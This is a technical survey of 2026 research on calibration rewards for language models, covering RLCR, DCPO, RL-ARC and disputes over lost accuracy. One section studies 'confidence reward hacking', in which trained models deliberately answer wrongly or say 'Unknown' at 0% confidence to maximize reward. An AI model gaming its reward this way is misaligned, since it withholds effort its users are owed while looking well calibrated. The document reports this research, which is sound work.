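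When one model abstains, the question can also be passed to another. Mohamadi and colleagues passed each MATH problem from the most cautious model to less cautious ones until one answered. This gave 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong, with an average of 1.58 responses per problem. It recovered the answers lost to abstention but also brought back most of the errors. Stopping before the model trained without a penalty gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, about the same as using only the model trained with a penalty of 1.

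### What laboratories say they want

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the preprint for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, call this ranking vague because it gives no threshold. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that adds 1 for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one, which is the threshold rule at 50%.

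These statements describe intended behavior and evaluation, so they do not establish which rewards either company uses in training. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 2.6% for o4-mini. This is a large change between OpenAI's models, but the rates do not show which part of training caused it.

No single confidence threshold suits every use. As Kalai and colleagues note, making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than giving the wrong capacity limit for an elevator. They also acknowledge that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, so the model usually has to infer the stakes from the question.

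## Rewards that can be gamed, 2026

Developers who give credit for "I don't know" want a model to give up on questions it would probably get wrong. A badly balanced calibration reward can unintentionally have the same effect. If the penalty for misplaced confidence is too large relative to the reward for a right answer, the model gets the most reward by writing an answer that is certainly wrong and giving it 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues named this "confidence reward hacking" in July 2026. They worked out which rewards encourage it, and trained three small models on 13 rewards to see whether it happens.

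### Three conditions for a safe reward

Let f(c) again be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

E(c, p) = p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c).

The paper calls a pair of functions "non-hackable" if it meets three conditions:

1. Interpretability: as confidence rises, a right answer earns more and a wrong answer earns less.
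2. Proper scoring: for every p, stating c = p earns the most on average.
3. Best effort: the average reward for honest confidence, E(p, p), rises with p.

Proper scoring implies interpretability, so a designer has only two conditions to check. Each condition has a weaker version that allows ties. The correctness-only reward satisfies only the weaker versions because it ignores the stated confidence, c.

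The best-effort condition prevents a model from earning more by deliberately answering badly. Suppose a model that stated its confidence honestly earned more when it had a 10% chance of being right than when it had a 20% chance. A model with a 20% chance could then write gibberish half the time, try properly the other half, and always state 10%. It would be perfectly calibrated, because it would be right 10% of the time, and it would earn more than if it had tried every time and stated 20%.

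For smooth f and g, the paper's main theorem says that a pair is safe, at least in the weaker sense, exactly when there is a function v(c), never negative, with

- f′(c) = (1 − c) v(c) and g′(c) = −c v(c),
- f(0) ≥ g(0).

(The paper uses h = −v, and f(0) and g(0) stand for the limits as c approaches 0.)

The first line makes the scoring rule proper. It restates Gneiting and Raftery's general formula, with v as the second derivative of their convex function G. If a model raises its stated confidence slightly from 80%, its score for a wrong answer must fall by four times as much as its score for a right answer rises. When 80% is the honest number, right answers are four times as common as wrong ones, so the gains and losses cancel and the model has no reason to change its stated confidence. If v is positive everywhere, only the honest number gives the best expected score.

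The second line ensures best effort. When the first line holds, the honest reward grows with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). Since f never falls and g never rises, this difference is smallest at zero, so a designer only has to check that a right answer at zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. Damani and colleagues had already shown that RLCR is safe and that a bounded scoring rule needs a large enough bonus for correctness, and this condition gives exactly how large that bonus must be.

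Tan and colleagues also prove that every safe reward is a weighted sum of the threshold scores that Kalai and colleagues proposed, plus constants for right and wrong answers.

### The test applied to three rewards

RLCR gives right and wrong answers the same reward, 0, at zero confidence, so a wrong answer has no advantage. If the Brier term counted double, a right answer at zero confidence would earn 1 − 2 = −1 while a wrong one would still earn 0, so the model could earn more by answering wrongly. An unclipped log score has the same problem, because a right answer at zero confidence earns minus infinity.

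An honest attempt earns p² on average under RLCR, and p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p with the doubled Brier term. The last column uses the log version that Damani and colleagues tested:

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Correctness minus twice the Brier score | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
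| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0 in every column. On average, this beats an honest attempt when the chance of being correct is below 50% with the doubled Brier term, or below about 65% with the log score. The log score also creates a stronger incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, since an honest attempt can earn up to 0.31 less on average, compared with 0.125 less for the doubled Brier term.

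If the Brier term has weight k, a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − k, while a wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest weight at which a wrong answer can never earn more than a right one.

Tan and colleagues offer a recipe for making a model give up below a chosen threshold. It takes a safe reward and subtracts f(t) from the reward for right answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones. Applied to RLCR, the recipe gives an honest attempt (p − t)² on average and a wrong answer at zero confidence t², so trying earns more reward only when p is above 2t. The threshold is therefore 2t, not t as they present it, and a developer who wants the model to give up below 50% has to set t to 25%. That setting gives the doubled Brier reward again, apart from its scale and an added constant.

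### What three small models learned

Three small open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, were trained with variants of GRPO that omit division by the standard deviation, using eight responses per question. The models were told that their score depended on both correctness and confidence, but the instructions did not mention the option of answering wrongly. That option was mentioned in the artificial task on which Damani and colleagues had seen a log reward collapse.

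Qwen2.5-3B trained on four datasets: Big-Math, a harder mathematics set called DeepMath-103K, ordinary HotpotQA, and HotpotQA with key paragraphs missing from two thirds of the questions. Its accuracy on test questions from the same dataset was:

| Reward | Big-Math | DeepMath-103K | Modified HotpotQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4% | 42.4% | 42.0% | 65.7% |
| RLCR | 66.8% | 40.6% | 41.7% | 65.0% |
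| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 67.1% | 0.0% | 28.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness plus log score | 63.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% | 64.7% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without a correctness bonus, all three models stopped answering. Their accuracy never exceeded 1%, and the researchers measured abstention in two of the models and found rates of at least 94%.

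The same model abused the doubled Brier reward on some datasets and not on others. The reward did no visible harm on Big-Math, even on the hardest third of the problems, where accuracy was 31.9%, compared with 32.3% for the correctness-only reward. Yet an honest attempt at many of those problems must have earned less than giving up. The theorem shows that this incentive exists, but not whether a model will learn to exploit it during training, and Tan and colleagues leave that question open.

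On modified HotpotQA, the number of key paragraphs in the prompt largely determines how hard a question is. Each cell below gives accuracy with both paragraphs, one and none:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63%, 43%, 21% | 67%, 43%, 21% | 64%, 39%, 17% |
| RLCR | 63%, 42%, 20% | 66%, 40%, 19% | 65%, 40%, 21% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53%, 23%, 10% | 65%, 32%, 14% | 61%, 22%, 7% |
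| Correctness plus log score | 20%, 6%, 2% | 63%, 26%, 11% | 66%, 41%, 18% |

With the doubled Brier reward, Qwen2.5-3B lost 16% of its right answers when both paragraphs were present, 45% when one was missing and 54% when both were missing. One would expect this pattern from a model that gives up on questions it is unlikely to answer correctly.

In one example from the last training step, all eight responses named the television company W. Chump & Sons, with a confidence of 60% or 70%. In another, six responses said "Unknown" or something similar at 0%, while two answered "Hog" at 60% and 70%. In a third, all eight gave up at 0%. None of these responses had a confidence between 0 and the break-even point of 50%, which fits the theory, though the researchers picked the examples by hand.

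"Unknown" is arguably a good reply when the prompt lacks the needed facts, but the grader counted it as wrong. The paper leaves open whether a model should then guess with low confidence or say firmly that it lacks information. This defense of "Unknown" does not apply to DeepMath-103K, where the problems include the needed facts.

### Why the usual measures miss it

A model that gives up on hard questions looks excellent on every measure of confidence. These are Qwen2.5-3B's results on modified HotpotQA:

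| Reward | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Accuracy minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Correctness plus log score | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The worst model has the best ECE, AUROC and Brier score because answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated and easy to tell from a real attempt. The last column, the average RLCR reward, ranks the models correctly.

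Tracking accuracy during training may not reveal the problem either. Training Qwen3-4B on the doubled Brier reward raised its accuracy from 31.5% to 37.0% and also improved its calibration. A developer would see the lost accuracy only by comparing this result with correctness-only training, which reached 43.7%. According to a second language model that judged the responses, the model trained on the doubled Brier reward gave up on 29% of the questions, compared with 3% after correctness-only training.

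### Results that did not fit

Gemma did not exploit the log reward on modified HotpotQA. Its accuracy was 42.0%, higher than the 39.8% it reached with the correctness-only reward. On DeepMath-103K, the log reward also gave Qwen3-4B its highest accuracy of the 13 rewards, 78.7%. Correctness-only training reached 45.3%, but more than half of that model's test responses had an invalid format. Models trained with two of the safe rewards had the same problem. The researchers suspect the cause was overly long responses or the different sampling settings in the test. Because of these format failures, the DeepMath results are weak evidence about gaming.

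Elsewhere, safe rewards mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Outside DeepMath-103K, none left a model more than 3 percentage points below the accuracy of correctness-only training. The clearest exception was the paper's Brier-log hybrid, the reward with the harshest penalty for overconfidence. With it, Qwen2.5-3B solved only 26.4% of the DeepMath problems, compared with 42.4% after correctness-only training.

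A safe reward also does not necessarily stop a model from abstaining. When both key paragraphs were missing, the untrained Qwen3-4B abstained on 27% of the questions. RLCR reduced this only to 25%, while correctness-only training reduced it to 6%. A likely reason is that RLCR only weakly rewards effort on hard questions, so training does little to change the model's existing tendency to abstain.

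### Clipping the log score

Two changes together make the log score safe. The first keeps the confidence away from 0 and 1. In all the experiments, the model stated a whole number n from 0 to 100, and the training program converted it to (n + 0.5)/101, so a stated 0 counted as 1/202, or about 0.5%.

The conversion was not enough by itself, since it was already in place when the log reward failed. A right answer at the lowest confidence scored 1 − ln 202, or −4.3, while a wrong one lost almost nothing. The second change shrinks the log score relative to the bonus for a right answer. With a weight of 1/ln 202, about 0.19, a right answer at the lowest confidence scores exactly 0 and a wrong one slightly less, which removes the loophole. Wu and colleagues' larger bonus for a right answer has the same effect.

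With the smaller weight, Qwen2.5-3B stayed within a point of the correctness-only results, scoring 66.6% on Big-Math, 43.3% on DeepMath-103K, 41.9% on modified HotpotQA and 65.4% on HotpotQA. Calibration was often a little worse than with RLCR. On modified HotpotQA, ECE was 0.10 for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 0.06 under RLCR, and 0.10 for Gemma, compared with 0.07. The smaller weight may explain this, because a small error near 50% confidence is penalized less than half as much as under RLCR. The penalty is larger than RLCR's only when confidence is below about 11% or above about 89%.

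### Rewards that lean toward over- or underconfidence

Under RLCR, overstating and understating the true chance by the same amount cost the same. A designer can change this through the function v(c), which determines how much an error near confidence c costs. RLCR has v(c) = 2 everywhere. Tan and colleagues define two families of safe rewards around it, each with a setting k:

- Overconfidence-k has v(c) proportional to 1/(c + 1/k). Errors cost more at low confidence, so the model loses less by aiming too high than too low.
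- Underconfidence-k has v(c) proportional to 1/(1 − c + 1/k). Errors cost more at high confidence, so the model loses less by aiming too low.

In both families, any answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0, and a right answer with full confidence gets 1. As k approaches 0, both approach RLCR. As k grows, the first approaches the correctness-only reward and the second approaches the Brier-log hybrid, which gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one.

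The second and third columns below give the average cost of stating 80% or 40% when the true chance is 60%. The last two show how far Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence was above its accuracy after training, in percentage points:

| Reward | Cost of stating 80% | Cost of stating 40% | Overconfidence, Big-Math | Overconfidence, modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 32 | 55 |
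| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 18 | 23 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 4 | 1 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 | 2 | 6 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.065 | 0.043 | −4 | 6 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 | 1 | 5 |

The paper describes these results as a spectrum from more to less overconfidence. The first three rows fit that description, but from Overconfidence-4 onward the differences are small and in no consistent order. The strong overconfidence at the top may be due more to the size of the penalty than to its direction, because Overconfidence-1000 barely penalizes errors in either direction. The names are also relative, since Qwen2.5-3B remained overconfident by about 11 points on ordinary HotpotQA even with the hybrid.

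Leaning toward underconfidence can slow learning. Although these models start out overconfident, their less confident answers are still somewhat more likely to be wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest that a harsh penalty at high confidence favors these answers, leaving the model with fewer right answers to learn from. The hybrid also offers little reward for progress on hard questions. At a 20% chance of being right, an honest attempt receives an average reward of 0.02, about half as much as under RLCR. This may have contributed to the hybrid's poor result on DeepMath-103K, where Qwen2.5-3B was right only 16% of the time before reinforcement learning.

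### Failed runs and noisy grades

Some runs failed for reasons unrelated to gaming. Three runs on modified HotpotQA, one of them with RLCR, got stuck at an average confidence of about 10% for hundreds of steps while accuracy kept rising. In one response, the model gave the right answer, wrote that it came directly from a source, and then stated a confidence of 10. It had probably treated the scale as 0 to 10. On hard questions, an overconfident model gets a higher reward for stating 10% than 95%, so the reward reinforced the mistake. The researchers reran these experiments and reported the new runs.

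Two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, learned for a while on Big-Math and then collapsed under every reward tested, which suggests that the training algorithm was the cause. The reported results therefore come only from successful runs, on models of at most about 4 billion parameters. A larger model would get more questions right and so have fewer occasions to give up, but it might also learn to exploit the loophole sooner.

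The grading was also noisy. On HotpotQA, an answer counted as right if its words overlapped enough with the reference answer, so here too the stated confidence partly reflects what the grader accepts. The theory and the experiments both treat each answer as wholly right or wrong, and partial credit is left to later work.

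## The dispute over lost accuracy, 2026

A calibration reward that can't be gamed may still leave a model less accurate than correctness-only training would. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss with RLCR, and the safe rewards that Tan and colleagues tested mostly kept accuracy within three points of the correctness-only reward's. Other groups that trained models with RLCR in 2026 reported losses of up to ten points. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Ma, Wen and colleagues argue that such losses have a systematic cause. They say that in an overconfident model, the changes that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration.

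### Confidence under correctness-only training

Ma and colleagues first measured how the correctness-only reward affects confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, about 40,000 mathematics problems, and tracked its confidence on AIME24, the 30 problems from a 2024 American competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Overconfidence, measured by a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

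These overconfidence figures match the paper's five-benchmark averages for token probabilities. When the same models had to state their confidence, overconfidence fell, from 0.426 to 0.363. Ordinary ECE fell on both readings, from 0.311 to 0.248 for token probabilities and from 0.435 to 0.372 for stated confidence, while accuracy rose by 11 points. (By the paper's formula, the overconfidence measure can't exceed ECE, yet 0.362 is larger than 0.248, so the paper must have calculated the two differently.)

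Discrimination did get worse, with AUROC falling from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also found that GRPO steadily worsened the ranking of right and wrong answers as accuracy rose. In *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026), which trained models to answer questions about medical images, stated confidence was widely spread before correctness-only training and mostly near the maximum afterwards. The evidence that a correctness-only reward makes confidence less informative is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raises ECE.

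Ma and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to the correctness-only reward, which they claim is highest only when a model puts all its probability on a single right response. Their proof establishes less, since a model that spreads its probability over several right responses earns the same reward.

### Two gradients that point apart

The argument for a conflict concerns one question at a time. Let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence that goes with it. The model's accuracy A and average confidence C are the averages of R and φ over its possible responses.

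Suppose training can adjust the probability of every response separately. The most direct way to raise accuracy is then to change each response's log-probability in proportion to R − A, so that right responses gain and wrong ones lose. Such a step changes average confidence in proportion to the average of (R − A)(φ − C), which is the covariance of R and φ. If right responses tend to have higher confidence, the covariance is positive, and a step toward accuracy also raises average confidence. But an overconfident model needs its average confidence to fall. With a calibration loss ℓ that grows with C whenever C is above A, the inner product of the two improvement directions is

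−(∂ℓ/∂C) × Cov(R, φ),

which is negative.

The proof explicitly assumes that the model is overconfident and that its right responses have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Both assumptions are plausible. The proof also implicitly treats the accuracy in the calibration loss as a fixed target, although the same training step raises it.

The result depends on this third assumption. For example, a model that is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.9 on right responses and 0.8 on wrong ones, has an average confidence of 0.84, so it is overconfident by 0.44. A small step of size s toward accuracy raises average confidence by 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 × s = 0.024s but raises accuracy by 0.4 × 0.6 × s = 0.24s, so the gap between them shrinks. In general, confidence rises by d times as much as accuracy, where d is the difference in average confidence between right and wrong responses. Since d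 can't exceed 1, the gap never widens.

RLCR also compares each response's stated confidence with whether that response was right, instead of comparing two averages. In the example, the Brier penalty is 0.01 for a right response and 0.64 for a wrong one, so the penalty strengthens the incentive to be right. If a right and a wrong answer both state confidence c, the right one earns 2c more under RLCR, compared with 1 more under the correctness-only reward. RLCR therefore gives a weaker incentive to be right when confidence is below 50%, unless the training algorithm rescales the rewards.

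RLCR could still reduce accuracy in practice without contradicting its theorem. The theorem shows that a model earns the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to do this in 120 training steps with eight responses per question. RLCR gives each response a single reward, which GRPO applies to all of its tokens. A sound solution followed by a badly chosen confidence therefore gets less reinforcement than the same solution followed by a good one, and with few samples this adds noise to what the model learns about solving problems.

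### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), splits the response so that each part gets its own reward:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. The trainer samples eight responses to each question and gives each a correctness reward of 1 or 0.
3. Each response gets a confidence target halfway between the group success rate and its own result. The confidence reward is minus the distance between the stated confidence and this target.
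4. The trainer calculates two GRPO advantages, one from each reward.
5. A mask applies the first advantage only to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and the second only to the tokens of the confidence.

The group success rate makes the target steadier because the average of eight results has the same expected value as a single result, which is either 0 or 1, but an eighth of the variance. The response's own result keeps the target different for right and wrong answers to the same question.

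Suppose the model gives four responses to a question, two of them right. The table compares the advantages under RLCR and DCPO, with the division by the standard deviation in both cases:

| Response | RLCR, all tokens | DCPO, reasoning and answer | DCPO, confidence target | DCPO, confidence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, states 90% | +1.18 | +1 | 75% | +0.86 |
| Right, states 40% | +0.68 | +1 | 75% | −0.12 |
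| Wrong, states 40% | −0.46 | −1 | 25% | +0.86 |
| Wrong, states 90% | −1.39 | −1 | 25% | −1.59 |

Under DCPO, both correct solutions get the same reinforcement regardless of the confidence stated after them. In the third response, training discourages the solution but encourages the low confidence that follows it. The separation is incomplete because the same weights produce both the solution and confidence tokens, so an update for one can change the other.

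### Results in mathematics and code

The main comparison trains Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR and tests it on five mathematics benchmarks: MATH-500, two AIME competitions and two AMC competitions (easier contests from the same series). The ECE in the second row comes from token probabilities and the others from stated confidence:

| Model | AIME24 accuracy | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
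| Untrained, asked for confidence | 25.8% | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness-only, not asked | 42.5% | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness-only, asked for confidence | 40.0% | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 32.8% | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 41.6% | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Ma and colleagues use AIME24 to illustrate the accuracy lost with RLCR. The RLCR model scored 32.8% on it, while the model trained only for correctness, which was also asked for its confidence, scored 40.0%. Over all five benchmarks, the gap between these two models is only 0.9 points. RLCR scored higher on MATH-500 and both AMC sets and lower on both AIME sets.

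The correctness-only model had trained without any request for confidence, and adding one at test time lowered its accuracy by three points. When that model is tested without the request, as it was trained, its average lead over RLCR grows to 3.9 points, and RLCR is behind on every benchmark. This is the relevant comparison for a developer deciding whether a model should state confidence at all. Isolating the effect of the calibration reward would require a model that states confidence during training but earns reward only for correctness, which the paper does not include. DCPO comes closest, and its 60.8% accuracy suggests that stating confidence need not reduce accuracy if the model trains with the request.

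The averages are also less reliable than they look, because the AIME and AMC sets make up four fifths of each average but contain only 145 problems in total. A single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on its benchmark.

RLCR also reduced accuracy on other tasks and models, while DCPO did not. On three sets of programming problems, average accuracy was 51.4% with the correctness-only reward, 48.2% with RLCR and 51.5% with DCPO. In the same order, the mathematics averages for the larger Qwen3-14B were 64.3%, 59.8% and 64.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.3%, 28.8% and 36.5% on MATH-500. DCPO's calibration was usually at least as good as RLCR's, and its responses were not longer than those of the correctness-only model.

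Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and averaged the results over the five mathematics benchmarks:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Target is the group success rate alone | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| Target is the response's own result alone | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| Answer and confidence not separated | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| Confidence training not on the current model's responses | 56.3% | 0.223 |

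The fourth row is the best evidence for separating the rewards, but it doesn't look like evidence of a tradeoff between accuracy and calibration, since merging the rewards made both worse. The third row is a problem for the explanation because that version still lost two points, even though it keeps the mask and so rewards its reasoning tokens only for correctness. Either the noisier confidence target affected the reasoning through the shared weights, or two points is within the variation between runs.

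### The flaw in the distance reward

DCPO rewards confidence by its absolute distance from the target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With equal mixing, the target is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 after a right answer and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0 = 0.3 after a wrong one:

| Stated confidence | Average distance from target | Average squared distance |
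|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | **0.06** |
| 0.8 | **0.20** | 0.10 |

The model does best by stating 80% confidence, although 60% is honest. The average absolute distance to the targets is smallest at their median, which is 0.8 because that is the target six times in ten. The average squared distance is smallest at their mean, which is 0.6. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proves more generally that, with the same mixed target, the true success rate is still the best confidence to state under any strictly proper scoring rule. The problem therefore comes from using absolute distance rather than from mixing the targets. Ma and colleagues' own optimality theorem assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used.

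For a success rate p above one half, the best confidence to state is (1 + p)/2, and for p below one half it is p/2. The error approaches 25 points near p = 0.5 and disappears for questions that the model always or never gets right. Such questions are common in this training set. *Pitfalls* reports that 61% of Qwen3-8B's mixed targets were exactly 0 or 1. The error also shrinks if the model can recognize its mistakes, and DCPO's AUROC on AIME24 was 0.91. This may be why DCPO's measured calibration was good despite the flaw. On moderately difficult questions where the model can't tell whether it has made a mistake, it will probably still tend to be overconfident when p is above one half and underconfident when p is below.

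### Confidence in the reasoning as well as the answer

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tried to limit the loss of accuracy while keeping a single reward for the whole response. Their model states two numbers, a confidence q in its answer and a confidence r in its reasoning. The reward starts from RLCR's and subtracts

- 0.4(q − r)² if the answer is right,
- 0.15r² if the answer is wrong.

After a right answer, the model loses reward if it is sure of the answer but doubts the reasoning behind it. After a wrong answer, it loses reward if it trusted the reasoning. No grader checks the reasoning during training, so r, the model's stated confidence in its reasoning, can become accurate only through its link to the final result.

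The extra terms make the reward slightly improper. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model has no further information, the average reward is highest at q = 0.57 and r = 0.46. The resulting error in q is always toward underconfidence and is at most about three percentage points, which is small compared with the calibration errors the paper measures.

Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics problems from Big-Math, and one of them separately on HotpotQA. The table gives average accuracy on tasks like the training data and on other tasks:

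| Starting model and training data | Similar tasks: correctness-only | RLCR | RL-ARC | Other tasks: correctness-only | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 47.6% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 47.2% | 51.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 40.5% | 42.1% | 43.3% |
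| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 56.3% | 54.7% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 43.6% | 45.4% |

On similar tasks, RLCR lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 7.4 points and RL-ARC by 0.3 to 2.8. On other tasks, both methods gave higher accuracy than the correctness-only reward in three of the four comparisons. RL-ARC had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than RLCR throughout, for example 0.18 against 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.

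Results with other weights make the smaller differences in accuracy hard to trust. With weights of 0.3 and 0.1 in place of 0.4 and 0.15, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on mathematics was 54.1%, lower than RLCR's. With 0.6 and 0.2, it was 57.6%, higher than the correctness-only model's. Accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with the weights, so much of this variation may be due to chance. The distilled Llama model's seven-point loss of accuracy under RLCR is harder to attribute to chance.

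### The same comparison by other groups

Two groups repeated the comparison between RLCR and DCPO with Ma and colleagues' starting model and training problems, and got opposite results. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) also used the same five benchmarks in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*. RLCR was almost ten points less accurate than the correctness-only model, and DCPO, which is meant to prevent such losses, was five points less accurate. Both methods' accuracy declined during training as calibration improved. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that both methods were slightly more accurate than correctness-only training over eight mathematics sets.

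Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, compared RLCR with the correctness-only reward on a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All the figures below are average accuracy on mathematics:

| Study | Starting model | Correctness-only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 60.4% (57.4% if asked for confidence) | 56.5% | 60.8% |
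| Ni and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 63.8% (60.2% if asked for confidence) | 53.9% | 58.8% |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 62.1% | 61.0% | – |

The choice of baseline also matters in Ni and colleagues' results. RLCR's accuracy loss shrinks from 9.9 points to 6.3, and DCPO's from 5.0 to 1.4, when the baseline is the correctness-only model that was asked for confidence. But changing the baseline doesn't reconcile these results with the third row. RLCR's effect ranged from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 1.2 with the same starting model and training problems, so it must depend heavily on details such as the training algorithm, the prompt and the test problems.

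The losses seem larger on the hardest problems. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, RLCR scored 85.6% on MATH-500, compared with 86.0% for the correctness-only model, but 32.3% on AIME24, compared with 47.3%. The 4-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues trained with RLCR was 4.6 points behind on AIME but 4.2 points ahead on MATH-500. RLCR's weaker reward for correct answers given with low confidence could explain this pattern, but none of these studies tested this. When Ni and colleagues gave their mathematics-trained models factual questions, the correctness-only, RLCR and DCPO models were within half a point of each other in accuracy.

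Wang and colleagues tested the tradeoff more directly by varying the weight of the Brier penalty. This traded accuracy against calibration, and no setting consistently improved both. In a separate test, they set the weight to only 0.1 and computed confidence with a small network that took the model's activations as input. Accuracy on AIME24 was 49.6%, compared with 47.9% for the correctness-only model, but ECE was 0.224, about twice that model's. A light penalty can therefore preserve accuracy without improving calibration. RLCR's largest accuracy loss in this study was on graduate-level science questions, where it scored 37.6% against 47.6%.

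RLCR-style training can also leave stated confidence almost unchanged. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several lightly tuned attempts to train Qwen3-14B this way on trivia questions. The longest ran for 437 steps with 32 responses per question. During that run, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%.

Ni and colleagues avoid the dispute by keeping calibration out of the model's reward. They train a small separate network to predict correctness from the model's activations. The network learns from responses already generated during correctness-only training. Because the language model is never trained on confidence, its accuracy stays at 63.8%. The network's ECE is 0.096, slightly better than RLCR's 0.105, but the method requires access to the model's activations.

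## Choosing the confidence target and the starting point, 2026

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* suggests that reinforcement learning can leave stated confidence almost unchanged, even with a sound reward, because reasoning models start out almost always stating one of a few high values. Training therefore seldom compares these values with lower ones.

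The researchers sampled ten responses to each DeepScaleR mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the confidence stated for wrong answers clustered at the same high values as for right ones.

### Why rare values stay rare

Suppose a model picks one of several confidence values, and training adjusts a score for each value that determines how likely the model is to write it. Let πᵢ be the probability of writing value i, uᵢ the average Brier reward for writing it, and J the average reward over all the values. The derivative of J with respect to the score of value i is

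πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

Even a very good confidence value therefore gains probability slowly if the model rarely writes it. If one value has probability 1 − ε, the absolute values of the derivatives sum to at most 2ε times the difference between the highest and lowest uᵢ.

For example, take an answer with a 30% chance of being right and a model that writes either 0.95 or 0.30:

| Probability of writing 0.30 | Derivative for 0.30 | Chance that any of eight responses writes 0.30 |
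|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.106 | 99.6% |
| 10% | 0.038 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.004 | 8% |

When the model states the honest value only 1% of the time, the push toward that value is 25 times weaker than at 50%, and most groups of eight responses contain no honest one to compare with the others.

This limits only the speed of learning. The derivative for the better value is always positive, so a long enough run would correct the confidence, but the runs in this study lasted only 160 steps. The calculation also treats each situation separately, while a real network shares weights across questions and can learn from one question to be less confident on another.

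When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model may just have moved its confidence toward its average accuracy. After training, its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, a set of hard quantitative problems, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

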